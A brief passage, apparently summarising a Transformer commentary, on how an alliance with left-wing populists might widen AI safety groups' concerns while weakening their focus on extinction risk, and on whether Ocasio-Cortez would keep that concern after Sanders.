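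A coalition could therefore lead AI safety groups to work on a wider range of dangers but pay less attention to extinction. The extent of both effects may depend on a few individuals. Transformer expects Sanders, who is 85, to pass the leadership of left-wing populism to Ocasio-Cortez, and questions whether the concern about extinction would continue under her.
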